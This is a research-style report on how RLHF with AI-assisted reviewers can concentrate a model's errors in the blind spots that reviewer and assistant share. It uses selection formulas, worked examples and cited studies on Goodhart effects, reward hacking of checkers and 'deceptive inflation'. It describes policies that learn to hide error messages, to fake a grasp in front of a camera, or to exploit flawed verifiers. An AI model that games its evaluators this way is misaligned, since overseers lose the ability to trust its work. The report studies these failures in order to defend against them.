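# How training pressure concentrates model errors where AI-assisted reviewers cannot see them

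## How AI-assisted review becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a well-made program. A reviewer can compare two outputs and say which is better. Because the reward depends on the reviewer's judgement, a program with a bug that the reviewer misses earns the same reward as a correct one.

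Reviewers miss more errors as outputs get longer and more technical, so researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have worked on assisting them with a second AI model that points out flaws before the person decides. This second model finds some bugs that the person would have overlooked but misses others, and the model in training learns from whatever the two of them approve. What happens over a long training run to the errors that both the person and the second model miss is still an open question.

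### The training loop

The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Each round starts with the policy, which is the usual term for the model in training. The policy produces a batch of outputs; in these experiments they were video clips, one or two seconds long, of a robot moving or a game in progress. A person looks at two clips and picks the better one, which took the contractors three to five seconds a pair. A separate neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict those picks. It gives every output a score *r* and turns the scores into a probability:

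$$P(\text{person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores predict that the person will pick A half the time, and a one-point lead for A predicts that they will pick it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded picks. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher, and the next round begins with outputs from the adjusted policy.

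Training uses a reward model because people are too slow to judge every output. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The reward model stood in for the person during nearly all of that practice. This saves a lot of labour, but it also multiplies mistakes. If reviewers regularly approve a certain kind of flaw, the reward model learns to score it highly and keeps doing so across thousands of outputs that no person sees.

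The loop is much the same for language models. In the standard recipe, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first teach a raw text-predicting model to answer questions. They then collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimize the answering model against the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization drops the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats it as raising almost all of the same issues, since human judgements still shape the result. The exception is work that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, where developers can reward correctness directly without using a reviewer's opinion.

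In this report, approval means a reviewer's verdict that an output is good. In practice, the reviewer often gives this verdict by choosing between two outputs, as in the robot clips. In either format, a flaw that the reviewer does not see does not count against the output.

### Assistants and AI graders

The assistant critiques the policy's output before a person judges it. If the output is a program, for example, the assistant reads the request and the program and writes a critique, perhaps quoting a line and explaining what is wrong with it. The reviewer reads the program and the critique, accepts or dismisses each comment, looks for other problems, and gives a verdict. Only the verdict goes to the reward model, so the critique affects training only by influencing the reviewer. The policy therefore learns to produce outputs that the reviewer and assistant, as a team, approve.

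An AI grader differs from AI-assisted review in that no person takes part and the AI model's own verdict is the reward. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, describing a Google DeepMind team's work, draw a similar distinction between "rater assistance" and AI raters. They also describe a hybrid that sends some outputs to people and others to an AI rater, for example according to how confident each kind of rater is likely to be.

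AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, which pushes developers towards AI graders. Lambert puts a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten, and a piece of AI feedback at under a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as high-noise and low-bias, and AI data as low-noise and high-bias. Bias matters more than noise for the problem of unseen errors, because the policy can learn to repeat a bug that a judge accepts every time, but not one that a tired reviewer lets through at random. It is not obvious where a team of AI-assisted reviewers falls on this scale. An assistant might make a careless reviewer more consistent, but it might also make many different reviewers overlook the same things, because they all read critiques from the same model.

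Experiments that use an AI grader alone are a limited guide to AI-assisted review because they leave out the human, who might notice what the assistant missed or dismiss a correct warning. Much of the evidence about training still comes from such experiments. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), for example, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in 36 main runs with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Repeating those runs with human reviewers would be expensive. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contractors took a median of around fifty minutes to write a critique of code.

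### A bug that gets through

In one example from McAleese and colleagues, the task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. The program works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with `/safedir`. This looks right and works on ordinary files, but the path `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` also starts with that text, so the function opens a file it should refuse.

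OpenAI's critic model flagged this flaw, but a weaker assistant might point out only that the function lacks a description and not mention the path check. If the reviewer reads that comment, sees nothing else wrong, and approves the function, the result is a miss, which means the approval of an output that is wrong.

Now suppose the team reviews 100 programs, all of them wrong in some way, and approves 17. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs it approves, is 17%, which for a team is the same as its miss rate. This rate counts only wrong programs, so it doesn't measure how often the policy writes them. In five of the 17 cases, the assistant raised the right objection and the reviewer overruled it. In the other twelve, the assistant gave no relevant warning. If the path-prefix mistake keeps appearing among those twelve, it is a joint blind spot, a kind of error that the assistant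 fails to flag and the human then approves. A policy that habitually checks paths this way will be rewarded nearly every time.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than RLHF and comes from economics. In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, Charles Goodhart argued that a regular statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

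*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes this more precise for machine learning. It defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the simplest, called regressional, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting the items with the highest measured values favours items that are good, but also items whose noise happened to be favourable, so the goal comes out predictably lower than the measure suggested. This happens with every imperfect measure, even if nobody cheats.

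This description closely fits review if approval is the measure and correctness is the goal, except that the gap between them is not all random noise. Some of it consists of blind spots that persist from one round to the next and that a policy can learn. The extremal variety on Manheim and Garrabrant's list also applies to review. In this variety, the optimizer reaches cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A team's false-positive rate on programs from the untrained policy might be 17%, but training changes the programs, so that rate may not hold for the new ones. The list also includes the causal variety, in which an intervention itself breaks the link between measure and goal, and the adversarial variety, in which another agent with different aims breaks it.

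Reward models predict human verdicts imperfectly, and a policy can exploit the difference even if reviewers miss nothing. This report is about a separate problem, training on verdicts from reviewers who miss errors, which would remain even if reward models predicted those verdicts perfectly.

### How the worry took shape

The 2017 OpenAI post that describes the backflip also gives an early case. A simulated robot trained to grasp an object learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human reviewers could not judge depth from the video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, which fixed this particular problem and in effect gave the reviewers a very crude assistant.

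By 2022 OpenAI had turned the idea into a research programme for language models. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people struggle to find every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. Models that learn from their ratings may produce work that looks good but contains "errors we systematically fail to notice". OpenAI proposed training assistants that point out flaws, help people understand the output and answer their questions. In the accompanying paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues hope that "an equally smart critique model" will help people see the flaws that a policy has learned to get past them.

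Their first results gave some support to that hope. When human writers had made summaries misleading on purpose, critiques raised the rate at which people spotted the planted flaw from 27% to 45%. This was a large gain, but people still missed the flaw in more than half of cases. The models were also better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. That limits the remedy, because an assistant can only help with problems it manages to explain. The study also trained its models on human demonstrations and labels, so it did not test what happens when a policy is trained on the verdicts of assisted reviewers.

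In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate the problems that better practice within RLHF could address, such as mistakes from haste or inattention, from those that would require moving at least partly beyond it. The latter include the difficulty of judging hard tasks at all and the fact that people can be misled. They argue that because a reward model learns from what people approve of, a policy can exploit any difference between that and what is good. They also describe a feedback loop that occurs when reviewers keep judging new outputs from the policy. Features that the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the data, and those it underrates disappear. McAleese and colleagues repeat the concern when introducing their critic, warning that training might "strongly" optimize against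 systematic flaws in human evaluation.

### Selection without a deceiver

The robot hand's policy did not need any notion of an evaluator to mislead the people judging it, though OpenAI's post describes the behavior as something like a trick. Some of its movements happened to look like grasping from the camera's angle, people preferred those clips, and training made those movements more frequent. The path-prefix bug could spread the same way. The policy only has to make the mistake sometimes and be rewarded when it does.

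*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically for a simulated human reviewer who has no assistant and sees only part of what happened. In one example, an AI system installs software and can hide error messages from the reviewer. Seeing no error, the reviewer leans towards believing that all went well, so RLHF favours hiding the messages. More generally, RLHF favours the policy whose behaviour looks best given what the reviewer sees and believes. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, if this policy falls short of the truly best one, it must make the reviewer overestimate it more than they would the best policy (deceptive inflation), sacrifice real performance to make a better impression (overjustification), or both.

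Deceptive inflation describes how much better behaviour looks than it is, on average. Lang and colleagues distinguish it from deceptive alignment, in which a hypothetical AI system acts as if it shared its overseers' goals while planning a later takeover, and from definitions of deception that require intention. Selection does not rule out deceptive alignment or intentional deception, and a policy that did model its reviewers could presumably find their blind spots faster. But evidence for selection is not evidence of scheming, and selection may be present even when a developer finds no sign of scheming.

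### What an assistant might do to the errors that remain

An AI assistant helps reviewers catch some errors they would otherwise miss. Training then penalises those errors, and the policy makes fewer of them. Penalties for careless file handling might make the policy more careful in general, so that the path-prefix bug, which the assistant misses, becomes rarer along with the bugs it flags. Or the policy might learn to avoid only the errors that are penalised.

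These invented figures illustrate the worse outcome. Before training, the policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are wrong, and the team misses 17 of those. After training, 40 in 1,000 are wrong and the team misses 16. Users are better off, with 60 fewer faulty programs, but the false-positive rate has risen from 17% to 40% because nearly all the errors that training removed were ones the team could already see. This is an example of concentration, which is a rise during training in the share of remaining errors that the team misses, whether or not the total falls. Further training could also make things worse in absolute terms, if the policy learned to make errors that the team misses instead of writing correct programs, which is harder.

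The team could not detect this from its approval figures. If it approves every correct program, its approval rate in this example rises from 91.7% to 97.6%, which looks like success. Casper and colleagues point out that when the same human approval is used both to train a model and to evaluate it, failures of training and evaluation occur together. To find out how the errors changed, someone has to run a hidden audit, which checks true correctness without feeding into the reward or being shown to the reviewers.

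## Why selection leaves the errors reviewers miss

The figures in the example of the 1,000 programs were chosen so that the false-positive rate would rise from 17% to 40%. A standard result about RLHF lets us calculate such figures from three inputs: how often the starting policy makes each kind of error, how often the team approves that kind, and how strongly training selects for approval.

### The selection formula

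The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become and averages it over the trained policy's outputs. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,a(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here *y* is one possible output, π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting policy produces it, and π(*y*) is the probability that the trained policy does. Approval, *a*(*y*), is the probability that the team approves the output. The first sum is average approval and the second is the KL divergence. β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so 1/β measures the strength of selection.

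At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. So *a*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must have the same value for every output, and solving for π(*y*) gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Dividing by *Z*, the sum of the numerators over all outputs, makes the new probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the full proof. Training multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends only on approval, so correctness affects the result only as far as the team can recognise it.

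*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls this an idealized form of the training developers run. The idealized form assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the team's approval rates stay fixed. It also simplifies the reward by using approval itself, whereas a real reward model gives a score with no upper limit and predicts approval imperfectly.

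Selection also compounds when developers train in rounds and measure drift in each round from the policy the previous round produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by *k*, so five rounds at 1/β = 1 select as strongly as one round at 1/β = 5. In the paper's experiments, the two methods matched on the reward model's score, but training in rounds did significantly better on the true reward, a difference the formula does not explain.

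### A worked example

Suppose a policy produces three kinds of output. Correct outputs make up 70%, and the team approves them with probability 0.95. Error X makes up 25%, and the assistant usually flags it, so the team approves it with probability 0.1. Error Y makes up the remaining 5%. It is a joint blind spot, so the team approves it with probability 0.9.

With 1/β = 5, the factor *e*^(5*a*) is 115.6 for correct outputs, 1.65 for X and 90.0 for Y. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 80.9, 0.41 and 4.5, which add up to 85.8. Dividing each by that total gives shares after training of 94.3%, 0.5% and 5.2%.

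The table compares this with the same training without an assistant, where a lone reviewer approves X with probability 0.6 and the other approval probabilities stay the same.

| | Correct | Error X | Error Y | Wrong and approved | Miss rate on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With assistant, before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 7.0% | 23% |
| With assistant, after training | 94.3% | 0.5% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 83% |
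| No assistant, before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 19.5% | 65% |
| No assistant, after training | 89.5% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 74% |

The assistant reduces harm here, since fewer wrong outputs get past review with it than without it, both before and after training. But it also concentrates the errors in Y. After training, Y makes up 92% of errors with the assistant and 47% without it, because the assistant helped remove nearly all of the other kind of error.

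The assistant also helps less after training. On the starting policy's outputs, it cuts the wrong-and-approved share by almost two thirds, from 19.5% to 7.0%. After training, the cut is under 40%, from 7.8% to 4.8%, because training on the lone reviewer's verdicts would have removed much of X anyway. A developer who tested this assistant on a fixed set of outputs would overestimate its benefit at the end of training.

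The example is an extreme case because the assistant is useless against Y. Real teams come closer to this extreme the more their human reviewers and assistants miss the same errors.

### When approved errors multiply

This example keeps the same team and strength of selection but starts from a policy that is worse at the task, with 10% correct outputs, 70% X and 20% Y. Training changes these shares to 38%, 4% and 59%. The share of all outputs that are wrong but approved rises from 25% to 53%.

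A kind of output becomes more common only if its factor is larger than *Z*, the average factor across the starting policy's outputs. In the first case *Z* is 85.8, just under Y's factor of 90.0, so Y grows by about 5%. In the second case most outputs are X, which lowers *Z* to 30.7, so Y nearly triples. The total share of approved errors rises if approved Y outputs gain more than approved X outputs lose. In the first case the total falls, because approved X drops from 2.5% of all outputs to almost nothing while approved Y rises only from 4.5% to 4.7%. In the second case the total rises, because approved X drops from 7% to 0.4% while approved Y rises from 18% to 53%.

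With the same review team, the outcome therefore depends on what the policy can already do. When training removes the errors the team catches, other outputs take their place. These are mostly correct if the policy was already mostly correct. On hard tasks, where correct outputs are rare, the replacements are more likely to be errors that look right.

Even the second case has benefits. Correct outputs almost quadruple, and the share of approved outputs that are wrong falls from 72% to 60%. But someone who uses every approved output also gets more than twice as many wrong ones as before.

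The formula predicts that Y will eventually disappear, since its approval is slightly lower than that of correct outputs, but the gap is only 0.05, so Y declines slowly. Bringing wrong-and-approved outputs back down to 25% in the second case would require selection more than six times as strong, with 1/β at about 33. If reviewers liked Y better than a correct answer, perhaps because it looked simpler, stronger selection would make Y more common.

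*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of training to natural selection. It analyses GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each output against others written for the same prompt, and derives a similar rule: a type of output becomes more common while its score is above the current average. The average rises as bad outputs disappear, so an error can become more common early in training and rarer later. In the first worked example, Y peaks at 5.7% when 1/β is about 2 and is already declining when 1/β reaches 5.

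### Why an average miss rate is not enough

Rad and colleagues also reach a more reassuring result. If a checker accepts a larger share of correct outputs than of incorrect ones, errors die out, and noise in the checker only slows this down. If it accepts a larger share of incorrect outputs, errors take over. In a test without human participants, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks with artificial noise added to an automated checker, and found the switch between these outcomes where they had predicted it.

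By this measure the team in the worked example looks safe, with a difference of 0.95 − 0.23 = 0.72 before training. But the result assumes the same false-positive rate for every kind of error. The team's rate is 10% for X and 90% for Y, so the overall difference falls to 0.12 as X disappears. The difference is still positive and errors do become rarer, but the team has lost most of its ability to tell right from wrong. When the rates are equal, as in Rad and colleagues' model, the remaining errors spread out evenly over the different kinds instead of concentrating in one.

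Suppose a second team also misses 23% of errors on the starting policy, but misses X and Y equally often. After the same training, about 0.3% of all outputs would be wrong and approved, instead of 4.8% with the first team. A test that reported only the overall miss rate on the starting policy's outputs would give the same result for both teams.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automated checkers, calls a checker's error random if it is unrelated to the particular prompt or response once correctness is known, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Frequency therefore matters as well as acceptance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* multiplies the two to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, and calls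 the product exposure.

Experiments with automated checkers fit this distinction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added different faults to a checker and trained two models against each version. Random noise and systematic rejection of some correct answers both delayed learning but led to similar final performance. Systematically accepting some wrong answers, such as any containing a chosen word, made performance level off or collapse, depending on which feature triggered acceptance.

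Reward models show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with varying proportions of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the ground truth for evaluating the others. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models of similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. Under reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's shortfall was about 0.6.

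### Where training departs from the formula

If the team approves two kinds of output equally often, the formula keeps the ratio between them fixed. Real training may change that ratio, because all of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, and an update that makes one output more likely also changes others.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this with a fixed automated checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. It splits the growth of accepted errors, relative to accepted correct responses, into two parts. The first, hack bias, comes from the errors' own contribution to each update. The larger their share of accepted responses, the harder training pushes towards them. The second, leakage, is a side effect of favouring correct responses over rejected ones, which can either increase accepted errors relative to correct responses or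 hold them back.

In the simulations, as in the worked examples, the starting mix determined the outcome. When errors made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness improved. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it declined throughout. The checker's acceptance rate kept rising in all three cases.

They then tried a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was enough to pass. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% errors the checker accepted and 40% errors it rejected. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but 2.2% were correct.

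The formula would have predicted about half, since the checker accepted both kinds equally. Copying a hint is presumably much easier to learn than following the rules. The task was built to make cheating easy and had no human reviewer, so its numbers are weak evidence of how fast AI-assisted review would go wrong. But the result shows that the formula can be far too optimistic when the approved error is also easier to produce.

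### Filtering, shifting and finding

Three processes can raise the miss rate. One of them, filtering, removes errors that the team can see. In the first worked example, filtering causes nearly all of the concentration. X almost vanishes while Y becomes only slightly more common, so Y makes up most of the remaining errors. Filtering alone does no harm, but it leaves a developer with errors that reviewers often miss.

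Shifting weight makes Y itself more common. In the second worked example, Y rises from 20% to 59% of outputs. Users can then receive more wrong outputs than before.

Training can also lead to errors that the starting policy almost never made, though the formula barely captures this. Under the formula, an output with zero starting probability stays at zero, and an error that began at one in a million and was always approved would still be below two in a million after the training in the first example. Real training can raise these probabilities more, because reinforcing one output makes similar ones more likely and the next batch comes from the changed policy. A policy could move from a harmless shortcut to a new and serious flaw in a series of small steps, each of which the team approves.

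These processes correspond only roughly to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. Filtering is mostly regressional: selecting for approval favours correct outputs and also those that the team overrates. If the noise is independent of the goal and both follow a normal distribution, the goal's share of any gain in the measure is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

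With equal variances, half of an apparent improvement is real. The goal still rises whenever the measure does, so this regressional effect cannot reverse progress.

Shifting is a mixed case. The team's approval rate for each kind of error never changes in the worked examples, so the team is reviewing as well as before. But the effect looks extremal to a developer who tracks only the overall miss rate, because the 23% measured on the old outputs is badly wrong for the new ones. Finding new errors is fully extremal if the policy has moved to outputs on which nobody has tested the team. It becomes adversarial if the policy chooses an output because it predicts that the reviewers will miss the flaw, which requires some model of the reviewers.

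The causal variant can occur alongside any of these. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so reviewers may come to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

### Measuring overoptimization

The classic measurements of Goodhart effects in RLHF come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

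The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\gamma d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

The first is for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted the constants α and γ to the data separately for each method. They chose the first curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

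Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. They attributed the α term partly to regressional effects and the eventual decline mainly to extremal ones. They thought their GPT-3-generation models were not capable enough to produce adversarial effects, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

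Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold score. Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

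$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, supported the part about data. Returns diminish quickly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the full range they tested, increases the square root of log *M* by only about 40%.

None of these studies can show what happens to errors that the judge misses. Gao and colleagues treat the gold model as right by definition, so their setup measures only the gap between it and the smaller model that imitates it. They name this as the main limitation and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp as an example of what they left out. A developer can reduce overoptimization of a reward model by collecting fresh labels as the policy changes, but labelers who miss a type of error will approve it again.

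### Heavy tails

Selection can also go more badly wrong when the measure's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may offer no protection when a reward has such errors. Some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the starting policy and being no more useful, by very occasionally producing an output that the reward model overrates enormously.

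If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty instead leads to ever better outputs. Two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, although one test gave ambiguous results.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a related conclusion without assuming any particular kind of training. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong one, where it does harm. For thick-tailed errors, their analysis suggests that even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive, and that safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

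Approval lies between 0 and 1, which limits how wrong it can be about any single output. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. But a reward model trained on approvals may still give unbounded scores, in which case this protection would not apply.

The condition about independence is harder to satisfy. If an output is either right or wrong and approval runs from 0 to 1, any error in approval must underrate a correct output or overrate a wrong one. The error therefore depends on correctness, and the reassuring theorem does not apply. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For normally distributed goals and errors, this changed the size of the effect but not its general character. For a heavy-tailed error, they constructed a case in which pushing up the measure drives the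 goal to its minimum. In the worked examples, Y spreads even though approvals never exceed 0.95, so a heavy-tailed error is not necessary.

### What the evaluator believes

In the selection formula, approval is just a number attached to each output. Lang and colleagues explain where such a number might come from. Their simulated reviewer sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the outcome by how good it is on average according to that belief:

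$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here *s* is the actual history, *O*(*s*) is what the reviewer sees of it, *B* is the probability the reviewer then gives each possible history *s′*, and *G* is how good a history is. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF maximises the average of *G*_obs, the value of what the reviewer believes happened.

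In the example of the hidden error messages, RLHF rewards hiding errors only if the reviewer thinks hiding is unlikely enough. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a reviewer who is too suspicious takes the silence as a sign that nothing was done. RLHF then trains the model to print long logs that the reviewer would rather not read.

An assistant's critique would become part of what the reviewer sees, *O*, and would affect the reviewer's belief, *B*. A program with error X, which used to look much like a correct one, now comes with a warning, while a program with error Y still looks correct. Training maximises how good the outcome looks to the reviewer and assistant together, so the best strategy moves towards errors they still cannot distinguish from correct work. If the assistant revealed everything relevant and the reviewer understood it, the believed value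 would equal the real one and this incentive would disappear.

An assistant can also make a reviewer's beliefs less accurate. A reviewer who takes the lack of a warning as evidence that a program is sound may approve Y more readily than when working alone. In the first worked example, raising Y's chance of approval from 0.9 to 0.95 would leave 6.4% of outputs wrong and approved after training, instead of 4.8%, though this is still better than having no assistant. An assistant that raises many false alarms could instead lead the policy to pad its work with unnecessary checks and explanations to avoid criticism.

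The proof does not apply to assisted review without further work. It requires that the same events always produce the same observations, but a language model may write a different critique each time. It also describes the best policy for a fixed belief, while real reviewers learn. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would have no gap between believed and actual value, even without observing anything. Reviewers who kept track of the policy's behavior would narrow the gap, but training keeps changing that behavior.

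Lang and colleagues also tried building the reviewer's limited view into the training method. When the reviewer's belief was known exactly, this produced the best policy in three of four toy cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the feedback contained too little information to determine which behaviour was better. A joint blind spot may be like that fourth case. If a program with error Y and a correct program look the same to the team, more verdicts from that team will not separate them. Lang and colleagues suggest letting reviewers question the policy about what it did. This would help only if its answers were reliable, and ensuring that is an unsolved problem.

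## What people miss when an AI assistant helps them

The worked examples assumed that the team approves error X 10% of the time and error Y 90% of the time. A real developer would have to estimate such rates, perhaps by testing the assistant and some human reviewers separately on the same known errors and combining the results. That estimate can easily be wrong, because people and AI models often struggle with the same tasks, and people review differently once they have an assistant.

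### The joint miss rate

In the earlier example of 100 wrong programs, twelve of the 17 that the team approved had got past both the assistant and the reviewer. The rate of these joint misses is a product:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{assistant misses})\times P(\text{human misses}\mid\text{assistant misses})$$

If the assistant missed the errors in 24 of 100 flawed programs and the reviewer then approved half of those 24, the joint miss rate is 0.24 × 0.5 = 12%. A developer can measure the assistant's miss rate by running it on known errors. The reviewer's miss rate is harder to measure because it covers only errors the assistant missed, and these may be unusually hard for people to catch too.

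Suppose that 50 of the programs are short and 50 are long. Among the short ones the assistant misses four errors, and a reviewer who gets no warning misses a quarter of such errors, so one gets through. Among the long ones the assistant misses 20 and the reviewer misses 55%, so 11 get through. That accounts for all twelve. But the reviewer's average miss rate over the 100 programs is only 40%, so someone who multiplied the two averages would expect a joint miss rate of 0.24 × 0.40 = 9.6%. The other 2.4 percentage points are the covariance between the two miss rates:

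$$E[ah]=E[a]\,E[h]+\mathrm{Cov}(a,h)$$

Here *a* is the probability that the assistant misses the error in a particular task, *h* is the probability that the human misses it when given no warning, and *E* is the average over tasks. The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for the assistant tend to be hard for the human too. If the reviewer instead missed 55% of errors in short programs and 25% in long ones, the average would still be 40%, but the covariance would be negative and the joint miss rate would fall to 7.2%. The formula assumes that, on any single task, a miss by the assistant doesn't change the probability that the human misses the error.

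When covariance is positive, an assistant is less useful than separate tests suggest, but it can still be very useful. If this reviewer also missed 40% of errors when working alone, the assistant cut the number of wrong programs they approved from 40 to 17. These figures hold only for the current mix of outputs, and training on approval changes that mix.

### An old result about software

The idea comes from research on software reliability. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why independently written versions of a program can fail together more often than engineers had hoped when they ran several versions to make critical systems safer. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input was probably a hard one and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers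 never communicate. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same problem in software written by AI agents, with versions failing together in 429 cases when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. A problem that is hard under one method may be easy under another, so in theory the versions can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

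Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied the same mathematics to finding faults, which is closer to review. Their data came from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. Some students read the code and others ran tests on it. On the second program, the readers missed 44% of the faults and the testers 49.3%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%, but the fault-by-fault results gave 17.9%. One fault, for example, was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of readers. Two readers together would have missed 25.3%, so adding a reviewer who worked differently caught more faults than adding another of the same kind.

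On the first program the covariance was slightly positive, with a joint miss rate of 19.9% against a predicted 19.4%. The same two methods can therefore complement each other on one program and not on another. Similarly, an assistant that complements human reviewers on short Python functions may not do so on long ones.

### When the assistant proposes an answer

The students in the railway experiment worked separately, so one method could not influence how people used the other. That separation is lost when a reviewer uses an assistant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write and check software, and points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. In the formula, the assistant changes *h* itself. The same problem has arisen in medicine. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013),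 in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed data from 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer support, and warned that such aids can make decisions worse in ways that common assessments may miss.

The studies in the rest of this section tested people on fixed sets of questions or AI outputs. None trained a policy on the resulting verdicts, so they measure what people miss before such training could change it.

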